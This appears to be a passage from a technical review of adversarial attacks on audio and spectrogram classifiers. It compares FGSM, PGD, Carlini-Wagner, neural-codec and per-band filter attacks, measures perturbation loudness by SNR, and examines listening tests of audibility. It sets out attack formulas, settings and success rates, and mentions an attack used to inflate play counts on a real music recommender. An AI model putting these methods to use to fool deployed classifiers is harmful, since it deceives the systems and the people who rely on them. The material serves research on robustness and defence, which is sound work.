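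Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, accept any wrong label. The other two aim at a random wrong label and adapt a method of Carlini and Wagner from speech recognition. The first minimises

‖δ‖₂² + α · L(x + δ, t)

where δ is the perturbation, t is the target label, L is the usual training loss and α sets the balance. The second, the multi-scale version, replaces ‖δ‖₂² with a measure closer to sound. It computes spectrograms of the original and the altered recording with six window lengths, from 64 to 2,048 samples, and adds up the absolute differences between them, once on plain magnitudes and once on logarithms.

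All four methods use only the sign of the gradient, so the term that keeps δ small affects a sample only where it outweighs the term that favours the target label. The iterative attacks stop as soon as they succeed, or after at most 500 steps.

Prinz and Flexer tried many settings for each attack and reported the quietest one that fooled the network on at least 150 of the 200 recordings, and then the quietest that managed at least 180. No FGSM setting fooled it on more than 179, so the table gives that one:

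| Attack | Recordings fooled | Accuracy | SNR | Recordings fooled, louder setting | Accuracy | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 153 | 0.250 | −7.7 dB | 179 | 0.130 | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 152 | 0.171 | 40.1 dB | 191 | 0.026 | 16.5 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | 153 | 0.201 | 44.2 dB | 180 | 0.094 | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale Carlini-Wagner | 164 | 0.167 | 43.8 dB | 196 | 0.024 | 39.5 dB |

FGSM hardly counts as an attack here, since its perturbation has more than twice the amplitude of the recording at −7.7 dB and 17 times the amplitude at −24.8 dB. Subramanian and colleagues also found FGSM weak when the attack changes the waveform, though with much less noise.

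The other three attacks work with perturbations of about 1 per cent of the recording's amplitude or less. At 44 dB, if the recording has a root-mean-square level of a tenth of full scale, the perturbation is about 20 steps of a 16-bit file. Saving the altered recording in an ordinary format should therefore preserve the perturbation.

PGD's drop in SNR from 40 to 16.5 dB for 39 more recordings may be due more to the choice of settings than to the attack. In the louder setting, PGD typically needed only two steps, which suggests the steps were very large. An intermediate setting might have done nearly as well at a much higher SNR.

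The average SNRs include only the recordings on which an attack succeeded, which makes the attacks look better than they were. The averages are meaningful only alongside the number of recordings fooled. In the most extreme case, one setting of the multi-scale attack reached 64 dB but fooled the network on just three recordings.

Prinz and Flexer also tested white noise as a control, which Koerich and colleagues did not. At 42.2 dB, the noise reduced accuracy from 0.835 to 0.79, a loss of nine correct answers out of 200. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were 2 dB quieter on average but led to a loss of about 127. Loudness cannot explain a difference that large, so the network must be responding to the pattern of the perturbations.

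#### Is end-to-end better than projection?

Prinz and Flexer compare their results with those of Kereliuk and colleagues, and find that their own attacks have slightly higher SNRs and reduce accuracy much further. They quote the GTZAN result at 23.0 dB, the CNN results at 15.8 and 11.2 dB, and averages of 34.5 and 26.8 dB for the ten song excerpts. Their comparison leaves out the most successful attack in the earlier paper, which reduced the frame-based network's accuracy to 0.03 at 37.8 dB. The multi-scale attack had practically the same result, with an accuracy of 0.024 at 39.5 dB.

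The required confidence also differs. The adversarial examples at 40 to 44 dB had an average confidence of 0.44 to 0.55, whereas Kereliuk and colleagues required 0.9 in the GTZAN experiments with the lower SNRs. One paper uses full musical mixes and the other single notes, and one limits magnitudes while the other measures waveforms. On this evidence, projection can work about as well as an end-to-end attack on a network that is easy to fool. For CNNs, the end-to-end results are better by about 30 dB, but none of these studies ran both methods on the same CNN.

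The end-to-end method has the practical advantage that the attacker saves the same recording that the attack optimised, so the perturbation can't be lost in rebuilding the sound from a spectrogram. In a longer version of the study, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) also attacked a real-world music recommender this way and artificially boosted play counts.

### Rebuilding the sound with a neural network

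More recent attacks return to altering features and rebuilding the sound from them, but they rebuild it with a neural vocoder, a trained network that turns a mel spectrogram or similar features into a waveform. Unlike Griffin-Lim, a vocoder learns from real recordings what the missing detail usually looks like. Vocoders are also used in defence. *MDD* (2025) cleans the mel spectrogram of a suspicious voice recording, rebuilds the speech with the HiFi-GAN vocoder, and compares a speaker-verification system's scores for the original and rebuilt versions.

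In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered learned speech features and rebuilt the speech with a vocoder to fool speech recognition. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) applied a related idea to spectrogram classifiers in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*. They used a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress sound into a short series of numbers and expand it again. Another network learns to alter the compressed numbers, using gradients that pass back through the classifier, the log-mel calculation and the codec. Spectrogram consistency is not a concern because the codec outputs a waveform.

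AST misclassified 96.6 per cent of the altered spoken words, and CNN14 misclassified 99.1 per cent of the altered UrbanSound8K clips. When the attack aimed at one chosen label, it succeeded on 77.7 per cent of the words and 97.2 per cent of the clips. Once trained, the attack takes less than 7 milliseconds per recording, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack took between 6 and 13 seconds on the same two datasets.

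The comparison with older attacks is less convincing. FGSM fooled AST on only 8.9 per cent of the spoken words and PGD on 45.7 per cent, but Bhattacharya and colleagues gave PGD a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 0.01. A single step can move a sample across half its allowed range, which defeats the purpose of taking many small steps. They gave the Carlini-Wagner attack 50 steps, a tenth of what Prinz and Flexer allowed. The codec attack had no comparable limit on the waveform, only on the compressed numbers.

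Bhattacharya and colleagues report success rates and timings but no SNR and no listening test. As with mel inversion, SNR would be hard to interpret here, because a codec or vocoder changes the samples of a recording even when nobody alters the features. The difference between the original and the rebuilt sound therefore includes both the attack and ordinary reconstruction error. Passing unaltered recordings through the codec and counting how many labels change would help separate the two, but they don't report that count.

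## What do the perturbations look like, and how do they differ from those on images?

The measure used to limit a perturbation's size largely determines its pattern. FGSM limits the change to each spectrogram cell to ε and changes almost every cell by exactly +ε or −ε, so the perturbation looks like dense static in two shades. BIM and PGD use the same kind of limit and produce similar static, but a cell whose gradient changes sign between steps can end up anywhere between −ε and +ε.

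JSMA limits how many cells change but not how much each one changes, so it leaves scattered dots. On a photograph, they would look like specks of dust. On a spectrogram, each dot represents a short burst of sound, and how it sounds depends on its row. In a 64-band mel array that reaches 11,025 Hz, the lowest band is about 60 Hz wide and the highest nearly 1,000 Hz wide, so a dot in the bottom row is a brief hum and one in the top row is a brief hiss.

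DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack minimise the L2 distance, which is based on squared changes and so penalises large ones disproportionately. If two cells affect the score equally, changing each by 0.5 gives half the sum of squares of changing one of them by 1. The smallest perturbation therefore makes small changes to many cells, with larger changes in the cells that affect the label most.

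These patterns appear in whichever array the attack changes. When FGSM changes the waveform, it moves every sample by ε, so the perturbation is as strong in the pauses as in the loud passages. The perturbation's spectrogram, however, does not have equal steps. A waveform attack also can't produce isolated dots in the spectrogram, because changing a single sample puts energy into every frequency row of each time slice that contains it, which appears as a thin vertical line. The spectrogram better preserves the thin spread of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations, because a waveform's sum of squares is roughly proportional to the sum of its squared STFT magnitudes.

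### What the published pictures show

Sallo and colleagues show the spectrograms of one randomly chosen UrbanSound8K clip, a recording of children playing, after each of their six attacks on a ResNet-56, for all four of their input representations. They describe the altered spectrograms as visually very similar to the originals. The figure doesn't show the differences between them, so it is a poor guide to where each attack made its changes.

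Even a strong JSMA perturbation could be hard to spot in such a figure, because it may change very few of the roughly 1.2 million cells in each array. If the values run from 0 to 1, changing 100 cells by 0.3 each gives an L2 norm of 3, the average that Sallo and colleagues report across their attacks. Each changed cell would shift by about 77 grey levels out of 255, which is easy to see close up, but only one cell in 12,000 would change.

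Koerich and colleagues show an STFT spectrogram beside the perturbation that FGSM added to it, and say that people cannot see the difference it makes. Failing to see a difference is weak evidence that a perturbation is small. The audio they rebuilt after FGSM had an SNR of 14.6 dB, so the perturbation had about 19 per cent of the recording's amplitude. Raising a magnitude by 19 per cent adds 1.5 dB, and spectrogram pictures usually cover a far wider range. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, the colours run from black at −100 dB to white above −20 dB (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*), so a change of 1.5 dB is less than 2 per cent of the range.

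Subramanian and colleagues compared two attacks on a glockenspiel recording that ends in silence. The Carlini-Wagner attack added noise to the silent ending and spread the rest thinly over the file, so the spectrogram still looked much like the original. DeepFool added little to the silence and spread its perturbation across the spectrum.

The optimiser is a more likely cause of this difference than the size measure, which is L2 for both attacks. Carlini-Wagner uses Adam, which divides each value's step by the recent size of that value's gradient. Its first steps therefore move every sample by about the same amount, even samples that hardly affect the result. On the four-cell toy classifier, DeepFool's changes are in the ratio 2:1:1:3, while Adam's first step changes all four cells equally. The size term later shrinks the changes that don't help, but a search that stops early would leave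 some noise in the silence. The tanh formula adds only a little to this noise. It makes silent samples the easiest to change, but a sample at half of full scale still moves three quarters as far.

Kereliuk and colleagues give the example of an excerpt from the finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39, which their system labelled as classical before the attack and as reggae afterwards. The SNR was 21.1 dB. In a slice of 1,024 samples, the altered spectrum was very similar to the original apart from what they call "significant high-frequency deviations".

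Their network divides each frequency's magnitude by its standard deviation in the training set, which probably contributed to this. Music usually has much less energy at high frequencies, so the standard deviations there are small and the gradients with respect to the unscaled magnitudes are large. If one frequency's standard deviation is a hundredth of another's and both matter equally to the rest of the network, its gradient is 100 times larger, and the attack changes its magnitude 100 times as much in each step.

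Each of these pictures shows what an attack did to a single recording, so they aren't enough to show that the Carlini-Wagner attack usually fills silence or that perturbations of music usually collect at high frequencies.

### Where the energy falls

Prinz and Flexer give a little more evidence for high frequencies. They say that their attacks with SNRs around 40 dB are hardly noticeable, or sound like quiet high-frequency noise. This fits the explanation above, because their classifier's decibel scale makes quiet bands very sensitive to small changes, and the high bands are quiet in most recordings. But listeners may notice only the high-frequency part because the instrument masks the rest, so we can't infer from their description how much of the perturbation's energy is at high frequencies.

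Direct measurements are easier to find for speech recognition. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) compares the average spectra of one sentence, "I don't know you from Adam", before and after an attack. It also subtracts the two spectrograms slice by slice and averages the absolute differences over time. Relative to the speech, the changes stood out most at high frequencies, where speech has little energy. This doesn't mean that the attack concentrates on high frequencies, because a perturbation with equal energy in every band would also stand out most where the speech is weakest.

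The frequencies that a system uses also affect where the perturbation goes. *Dompteur* (2021) attacked speech recognisers that filter out everything outside a chosen frequency band, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. Only 11 of 20 attacks succeeded with a band of 300 to 3,000 Hz, and 12 of 20 with a band of 500 to 3,000 Hz. Narrowing the band left the total energy of the perturbation about the same but moved more of it inside the band. An attack on a classifier that uses frequencies up to 16 kHz may therefore look quite different from one on a classifier that stops at 8 kHz, even for the same recording.

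*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018), which uses a classifier trained on SpeechCommands, states that adversarial noise is not confined to any frequency band, whereas most of the information in speech lies at the lower frequencies. Its defence, based on this idea, adds random noise to one band at a time and checks how soon the label changes. The paper asserts the claim about frequency without demonstrating it, and its experiments use only one attack, which works without gradients. That attack starts with no information about which bands matter, so its noise could easily be spread more evenly across frequencies than a gradient attack's.

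*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) attacks systems that judge how something is said rather than which words are used. It compares perturbations of the waveform with an older attack on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum's shape. The waveform perturbation was much smaller, especially while someone was speaking, partly because the older attack has to rebuild the sound from the summary. Reconstruction alone, without any attack, distorted the speech as much as a waveform attack with ε = 0.101, about five times the ε of 0.02 used in the paper's listening test. Some of what looks like a perturbation in the older attack's spectrograms is therefore damage from reconstruction.

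#### High frequency means something else in an image

Papers on images also discuss the frequency of perturbations, but they mean spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) splits photographs into bands of spatial frequency and measures the cosine similarity of each band before and after FGSM and PGD, using four networks and three datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrays differ only in overall scale. It dropped most in the upper part of the low-frequency range, a trend that held across datasets, networks and attacks. This is a relative measure too, so a perturbation of fixed size reduces it more in bands where the photograph has little energy.

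A spectrogram has both audio frequency, which is the pitch each row represents, and spatial frequency, which is how rapidly values change from cell to cell. Raising the whole top row by the same amount changes the high audio frequencies, but the change has zero spatial frequency along the time axis. An FGSM mask whose signs flip from cell to cell has a high spatial frequency in every row, including the rows for the lowest pitches. The results on photographs therefore don't show which pitches an attack on a sound will affect.

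### Why a spectrogram is not a photograph

McLoughlin and colleagues warn in their review that spectrograms are not pictures, and Wyse (2017) makes many of the same points in *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*. Both start with the axes. The two axes of a photograph measure distance across the scene, so a cat is still a cat if it moves left or up. In a spectrogram, a dog bark that moves along the time axis is the same bark at a different time, but moving it up the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound.

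The shifted pattern may not be the same kind of sound. Suppose the rows are 43 Hz apart and a note has its fundamental in row 5, at 215 Hz. Its harmonics are whole multiples of the fundamental, so they fall in rows 10, 15 and 20. Moving everything up three rows puts the energy in rows 8, 13, 18 and 23, but a real note with its fundamental in row 8 would have harmonics in rows 16, 24 and 32. As Wyse points out, when a sound rises in pitch, its extent in the spectrogram changes as well as its position.

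Other frequency scales reduce this problem. The constant-Q transform, which is common in music analysis, spaces its rows by equal frequency ratios instead of equal steps. With 12 rows to the octave, the first three harmonics above the fundamental are about 12, 19 and 24 rows higher, whatever the pitch. *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019) argues that the same filters can then recognise a sound after a change of pitch. Mel spacing is nearly even at low frequencies and nearly constant-Q at high ones, so it only partly solves the problem.

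Resizing a spectrogram causes similar problems. Halving an object's size in an image makes the same object look further away, but halving a sound event's size in a spectrogram halves both its duration and the range of frequencies it covers. McLoughlin and colleagues note that this can change the sound's character completely.

#### Energy in distant rows

The pixels of an object in a photograph are mostly next to each other, but those of a sound in a spectrogram often aren't, because a single note puts energy into rows far apart and leaves the rows between them nearly empty. Similar patterns in different parts of a spectrogram may also be unrelated. McLoughlin and colleagues note that two matching textures in a photograph might both be grass, whereas a match between a texture below 50 Hz and one between 16 and 18 kHz is unlikely to help anyone interpret a sound.

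When a player strikes a note harder, many of its harmonics grow together. FGSM can raise one harmonic, lower the next and change the empty rows between them by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any simple change in how the instrument was played. Static on a photograph doesn't correspond to moving an object or changing the light either, but photographs usually contain some pixel noise from the camera. When the sign of the change is set separately for each cell of a magnitude spectrogram, the result often matches no sound at all.

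Wyse tested how much these differences matter by using image networks for audio style transfer, which tries to combine the content of one recording with the texture of another. With VGG-19, which was trained on photographs, the results were less convincing than style transfer on pictures and had audible artefacts. A small network trained on the sounds of ESC-50 did not introduce such artefacts. The experiment generated sounds, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on classifiers.

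#### Sounds mix, and silence exposes changes

In a photograph, a nearer object hides whatever is behind it, so almost every pixel belongs to one object. Wyse calls sounds "transparent" because several can have energy at the same time and frequency. An attacker who plays an extra sound therefore adds to the existing audio, whereas a patch stuck on a road sign replaces part of the picture.

The magnitude of the mixture, however, also depends on the phases of the two sounds. If a recording has a magnitude of 4 in some cell and the perturbation has 3, the mixture can have any magnitude from 1 to 7. An added sound can therefore lower a cell's magnitude, which is how a waveform attack removes energy from a spectrogram. To do this, the perturbation must closely match the original wave and oppose it in phase.

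A perturbation of equal strength in every cell, 40 dB below the loudest cell of the recording, changes the loudest cell by less than 0.1 dB but raises a cell 60 dB below the loudest by about 20 dB. Pauses and empty frequency bands therefore show the perturbation almost by itself, as the ending of the glockenspiel recording does. Photographs have a version of this problem, since noise is more obvious in a clear sky than in a forest. But the non-zero values in an 8-bit image differ by a factor of at most 255, or 48 dB, while the non-zero sample magnitudes in a 16-bit recording can differ by a factor of 32,768, or 90 dB.

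#### Colour

Some researchers colour the spectrogram to fill the three colour channels that image networks expect. McLoughlin and colleagues see no logical justification for this, because the colours depend on the software and even on its version. MATLAB, for example, changed its default colours in 2014.

Attacks on coloured spectrograms can produce another kind of invalid input. The colour scale uses only a small fraction of the possible combinations of red, green and blue, so an attack that changes the three channels separately will almost always produce a colour that represents no loudness. Wyse had a related problem after copying a spectrogram into all three channels. VGG-19 treats the channels differently, so the copies no longer matched in the output, and Wyse had to convert them back to a single brightness value.

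### One gain for each frequency band

Dettmer and colleagues designed an attack around the structure of sound. Their perturbation is a filter h with one gain for each mel band, held constant throughout the recording. It works like an equaliser with 128 sliders for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. A conventional attack on CNN14's full input of 1,000 frames could change 64,000 values separately.

The perturbation appears as horizontal stripes that are strong where the recording is strong and vanish where it is silent, so it leaves no noise in the pauses. It resembles a colour cast in a photograph, which strengthens or weakens each colour by the same amount over the whole picture. Multiplying each row of a photograph by its own constant is a worse comparison, because the result would look very strange. The colour comparison is quite literal for some audio networks, which treat frequency bands as channels,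 the way image networks treat red, green and blue.

The attack starts from a filter with every gain at 1, which changes nothing, and keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. It then repeats

hᵢ ← clip( hᵢ + α · sign( Σ ∂J/∂x′[i, j] ) ), summed over all time frames j

where x′[i, j] = hᵢ · x[i, j] is the filtered spectrogram, J is the loss, α is the step size, i numbers the bands and j numbers the time frames. The sum gives each band a single direction. The attack stops when the label is wrong or after a preset number of steps. Despite being a version of PGD, it has no random start.

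The printed rule seems to be mistaken, because it leaves out the factor x[i, j]. Changing hᵢ has more effect on x′ where the original value is large, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the gain is Σ x[i, j] · ∂J/∂x′[i, j]. Suppose a band has the value 10 in one frame and 0.1 in another, with derivatives of +1 and −3. The printed sum is −2, so the attack lowers the gain. The correct sum is 10 − 0.3 = 9.7, so raising the gain would increase the loss. The published code may well compute the correct gradient, but if it follows the printed rule, a corrected attack would probably fool the networks more often.

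#### How large is the change?

Dettmer and colleagues don't say whether the filter acts before or after the logarithm, which makes a large difference. They note that multiplying by a filter in the frequency domain is equivalent to convolving the waveform, which is how a real filter works. This equivalence applies to values before the logarithm, so it is more natural to read the filter as acting there. An ε of 0.5 then allows gains from 0.5 to 1.5, or −6.0 to +3.5 dB if the mel values are amplitudes. Many systems, including Prinz and Flexer's, pool squared magnitudes instead, which halves the decibel figures.

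| Limit ε | Change if the filter acts on amplitude | Change if it acts on power | Change if it acts on decibel values, for a cell at −40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 to +0.8 dB | −0.5 to +0.4 dB | −4 to +4 dB |
| 0.5 | −6.0 to +3.5 dB | −3.0 to +1.8 dB | −20 to +20 dB |
| 1.0 | silence to +6.0 dB | silence to +3.0 dB | −40 to +40 dB |

The last column would not describe an ordinary filter, because a gain below 1 would make the cell louder (halving −40 dB gives −20 dB) and quiet moments would change more than loud ones.

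If ε applies to amplitude, the change in each band is at most ε times the original magnitude, so the SNR can fall to about 6 dB when ε is 0.5. In a conventional attack, that SNR would mean very heavy noise. Dettmer and colleagues suggest limiting future filter attacks by SNR, as noise attacks often do. This would make the numbers comparable but treat a change of tone and a layer of hiss with the same SNR as equally large.

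An actual equaliser could only approximate some of these filters, because neighbouring mel bands overlap. For example, a pure tone may fall into two bands, one with a gain of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. An equaliser that makes the tone louder or quieter changes both bands by the same factor. The attack can therefore produce jagged filters that no time-invariant filter on the waveform would match exactly. Dettmer and colleagues propose using fewer bands, or choosing only from filters that model particular microphones and rooms, either of which would make the attack more realistic.

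#### What it did to PaSST and CNN14

Dettmer and colleagues started from published AudioSet weights and trained five copies of each network on each of ESC-50, SpeechCommands and NSynth, where the task was to recognise the instrument. During training they varied the recordings in several ways, including random changes in overall volume. They then attacked the test recordings under a range of limits and compared the results with those of a random search for filters within the same limits.

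Accuracy dropped substantially for both networks on all three datasets, even at small values of ε. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list the numbers. ESC-50 was the most vulnerable dataset, and its results also varied most between the five copies. Dettmer and colleagues suggest its size may be the reason, since only 1,200 clips remained for training after they set aside the validation and test clips.

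The gradient-based attack did significantly better than random search in every combination of network and dataset except CNN14 on NSynth, one of the six tested. The paper doesn't report how many filters the random search tried or how many steps the attack took, so the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

At ε = 1, the attacker can set every gain to zero, which turns every recording into the same array. The network then has to give them all the same label, which would be right for only 2 per cent of ESC-50 clips. Neither search found this solution reliably, which shows that the searches were not thorough. The measured accuracies are therefore upper limits on how well the networks would do against the worst filter, as Dettmer and colleagues acknowledge.

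They believe theirs is the first work on filter-based attacks of this kind, but related attacks are older. Prinz and Flexer describe experiments in which Sturm applied random filters to music and could make genre classifiers look much worse or much better than they were. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) used gradients to tune a filter whose gains change over time, and tested the attack by playing the sound through the air. *Audio Adversarial Examples*, a page by Interactive Audio Lab, describes this as an alternative to adding a perturbation to the waveform. The newer attack uses gradients, unlike Sturm's, and keeps each gain constant over time, unlike O'Reilly's. The constant gains make it a closer model of a microphone or a room.

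#### Training against filters

Dettmer and colleagues also trained PaSST on filtered examples, with a separate network for each limit from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. On all three datasets, these networks were much more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones, even when the training limit was very small. Their accuracy still fell when the attack limit exceeded the training limit. Training with larger limits slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings.

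The results are more encouraging than those of Sallo and colleagues, whose networks lost far more clean accuracy. But those networks had to resist changes to 1.2 million cells rather than 128 gains, which allows far more possible perturbations. Dettmer and colleagues also trained against the full iterative attack rather than a single FGSM step, and this took up to ten times as long as ordinary training on the larger datasets. They trained only one network for each limit, so small differences between the limits on ESC-50 may be due to chance, since ordinary networks there varied noticeably between training runs.

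## Can people hear the change?

Koerich and colleagues reported that people could not see FGSM's changes to a spectrogram, but their listeners could hear the attacks in the rebuilt music. Much of this difference comes from the decibel scale, which compresses a very wide range of amplitudes into a small range of greys.

### From grey levels to decibels

Suppose a log-magnitude spectrogram covers 80 dB, so its loudest cells have 10,000 times the amplitude of its quietest, and preprocessing scales this range to between 0 and 1. Attacks on photographs often let each pixel change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The same change on the scaled spectrogram is 80 · 8/255, or about 2.5 dB. The change in grey is as faint as on a photograph, but it raises a cell's magnitude by 34 per cent or lowers it by 25 per cent.

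To estimate how much noise this adds, assume that the step goes up or down at random in each cell, that the attacker rebuilds the sound with the original phases, and that the overlap between slices has no effect. The energy of the perturbation, as a fraction of the recording's, is then

½ · (0.335² + 0.251²) ≈ 0.088

The SNR is −10 · log10(0.088), or about 10.6 dB, so the perturbation has roughly 30 per cent of the recording's amplitude. A step of 8/255 on a photograph whose pixels have a root-mean-square value of half full brightness gives about 24 dB. The two differ because a step on a photograph adds a fixed amount of brightness, whereas a step on a decibel scale multiplies the magnitude.

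| Step in each cell | Grey levels out of 255 | Change in magnitude | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 dB | 8 | −25% or +34% | 10.6 dB |
| 1 dB | 3.2 | −11% or +12% | 18.7 dB |
| 0.31 dB | 1 | about 3.6% either way | 28.8 dB |
| 0.09 dB | 0.3 | about 1% either way | 40 dB |

To reach an SNR of 40 dB, an attack must therefore keep its changes to about a quarter of a grey level, which is too small to appear in an 8-bit image of the spectrogram.

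The SNRs in the table are slightly too low, because when neighbouring slices overlap by half, the inverse STFT averages away about half the energy of a random-sign perturbation. This adds 3 dB to every SNR. A real attack takes its signs from the gradient, so they may be less random. Koerich and colleagues measured 14.6 dB after FGSM, close to the 13.6 dB estimated for the 8/255 step with overlap included, although they may have scaled their spectrograms differently.

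### What listeners heard

Much of the evidence on music comes from researchers listening to their own examples. Kereliuk and colleagues released perturbed versions of ten song excerpts, with average SNRs of 34.5 and 26.8 dB. They called the perturbations "certainly perceptible", unlike those others had found for images, but described the distortion as very minor. The pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same.

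Prinz and Flexer could hardly hear their attacks at around 40 dB. At 16.5 dB, they noticed the perturbation but still recognised the instrument, as they did with FGSM at −7.7 dB. They considered the result too distorted to be meaningful only at −24.8 dB. They published examples but did not run a listening test.

Koerich and colleagues ran a listening test, which they describe as very limited. Four people, some of them experts, listened to pairs of original and adversarial music over desktop computer speakers. The two versions came in random order, and the listeners said whether they noticed a difference. On average, they noticed one in every pair. Most described a "small background noise" that was not nearly enough to change the genre.

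A test like this needs some pairs of identical recordings. Koerich and colleagues describe none, so a listener who expected a difference and always reported one would have got the same result. But quiet noise is harder to hear on desktop speakers than through headphones, so the test could also have underestimated how audible the attacks were.

#### A controlled test with spoken words

In a more careful experiment, Vadillo and Santana (2020, *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*) attacked a small CNN that recognises ten spoken commands from SpeechCommands, plus the classes "unknown" and "silence". The network computes a spectrogram from the waveform and reduces it to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients.

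Vadillo and Santana used universal perturbations, each a single fixed sound that an attacker can add to any recording of a given word. They built each one by accumulating DeepFool perturbations over 1,000 training clips, with the total L2 norm kept to 0.1 or less. On new recordings, the perturbations changed the label between 20 per cent of the time (for "silence") and 81 per cent (for "go"), averaged over five perturbations for each class. They chose this type of attack because ordinary DeepFool perturbations, computed separately for each clip, had been "undoubtedly imperceptible" in their first trials. Their results therefore apply to a louder kind of attack than the DeepFool attacks that Subramanian and colleagues ran at about 50 dB.

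Eighteen people took part. Each first heard 12 clips, some clean and some altered, named the word in each and rated how natural it sounded from 1 to 5. Each then did six ABX trials, in which the listener hears recordings A and B, then X, a copy of one of them, and has to say which one X is. Here, A and B were a clean clip and its altered version. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time by guessing, so always claiming to hear one doesn't improve the score.

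Vadillo and Santana sorted the clips by their average level and gave each listener clips from only one group. This gives six listeners and 36 trials for each group:

| Level of the original clip | Correct ABX answers | 95% confidence interval | SNR of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 50 dB) | 97.2% | 85–99% | – |
| Medium (50–70 dB) | 91.7% | 78–98% | 22 dB |
| High (above 70 dB) | 55.6% | 38–72% | 42 dB |

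I calculated the last column from their settings; it is not in their paper. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 has a root-mean-square level of at most 0.1/√16,000, or 0.0008 of full scale. This is 26 steps in 16-bit units, or 28 dB on the scale they used for the clips. They measured each clip by its mean absolute sample value, which is never greater than its root-mean-square level, so a clip at 50 dB is at least 22 dB above the perturbation.

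The ratings show the same pattern. In the quietest group, listeners gave 86.9 per cent of the altered clips a score of 1 or 2, meaning they heard an artificial sound or noise, compared with 14.7 per cent of the clean ones. In the loudest group, altered clips received the top two scores slightly more often than clean clips. The perturbations didn't stop anyone from understanding the words. Listeners misidentified 13 of 216 clips, and nine of those were clean.

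Vadillo and Santana conclude that people cannot distinguish the altered clips in the loudest group from the originals, but the results don't quite establish this. The upper end of the interval is 72 per cent, the score expected from a listener who hears the difference in 44 per cent of trials and guesses in the rest. With only six listeners in each group, differences in hearing or equipment could also account for some of the contrast between the groups, though it is far too large to be mostly chance.

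The pair published an extended version under their fuller surnames, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), with 36 listeners instead of 18. They again concluded that the usual measures of distortion do not reliably indicate what people hear.

### Is a perturbation at 20 dB inaudible?

Koerich and colleagues state that noise is imperceptible at an SNR of 20 dB or more. They credit this rule to *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) and say that experiments by Abdoli and colleagues support it. However, the Abdoli paper they cite is about classifying environmental sounds, not about attacks. The audio samples they link to seem to belong to another paper by the same group, on universal perturbations, where the SNRs ranged from 15.7 to 19.6 dB, just below the stated 20 dB limit.

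Du and colleagues ran a listening study through Amazon Mechanical Turk in which each participant heard 20 clean and 20 adversarial recordings of spoken commands. Participants recognised 93.5 per cent of the clean words and 92 per cent of the adversarial ones, and nobody heard the word that the attacker wanted the network to report. But about half of the participants noticed noise in the adversarial recordings, with 38.5 per cent finding them a little noisy and another 10.5 per cent finding them noisy. Du and colleagues take the study as evidence that the attack is stealthy, which is reasonable if stealth means that people still understand the word.

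The listening study can't confirm a 20 dB limit either. Koerich and colleagues quote SNRs of 15.4 and 17.2 dB for two of the attacks in *SirenAttack*, so the recordings people heard may have been below 20 dB.

The other listening results count against the rule. In Koerich and colleagues' experiment, BIM perturbations met it with an average SNR of 20.2 dB, but listeners still noticed differences. Kereliuk and colleagues could hear perturbations on average 7 to 14 dB quieter than those. Vadillo and Santana's medium-level clips all had SNRs of at least 22 dB, yet listeners matched X to the right clip in 33 of 36 trials. A limit of about 40 dB fits the evidence better, but no fixed SNR can guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible.

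#### What the SNR leaves out

SNR is least reliable as a guide to what people can hear when a clip contains pauses. For example, a five-second clip might have one second of barking followed by four seconds of silence, with steady noise added at an SNR of 20 dB, averaged over the whole clip. All the bark's energy falls within one fifth of the clip, so the SNR during the bark is 27 dB. The other four seconds contain only noise, which a listener will probably hear as soon as the bark stops.

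The SNR also weights energy at all frequencies equally, although people are much more sensitive to some frequencies than others. In a quiet room, a tone at 100 Hz has to be about 30 dB stronger than one at 3,000 Hz before a person with normal hearing can detect it. A low-frequency perturbation can therefore be inaudible even if a higher-frequency one with the same SNR is audible.

Playback volume matters for a similar reason. If someone plays music at 50 dB, a perturbation 40 dB below it is at 10 dB, which is quieter than the background noise of almost any room. Turning the music up to 90 dB leaves the SNR unchanged but raises the perturbation to 50 dB, which is easy to hear in a pause.

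Papers on speech recognition often use a different measure with the same problems. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text*, adopted the image convention of limiting the largest change to any single value. They expressed the result in decibels, as the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording. According to Vadillo and Santana, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 dB on this scale, and related papers treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable. A level of −30 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. People can usually hear that noise once the person stops talking, so a perturbation at this level may still be audible.

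The universal perturbations in the listening experiment were excellent by this standard. They averaged below −40 dB for every class except "silence", and were below −32 dB in about nine out of ten recordings or more. Vadillo and Santana then split each recording into the voice, defined as the shortest continuous stretch with about 95 per cent of the energy, and the background, which was the rest. They compared average levels as well as peaks. Almost every perturbation stayed well below −32 dB within the voice, but in the background most were above −32 dB by average level, and about half were above −20 dB.

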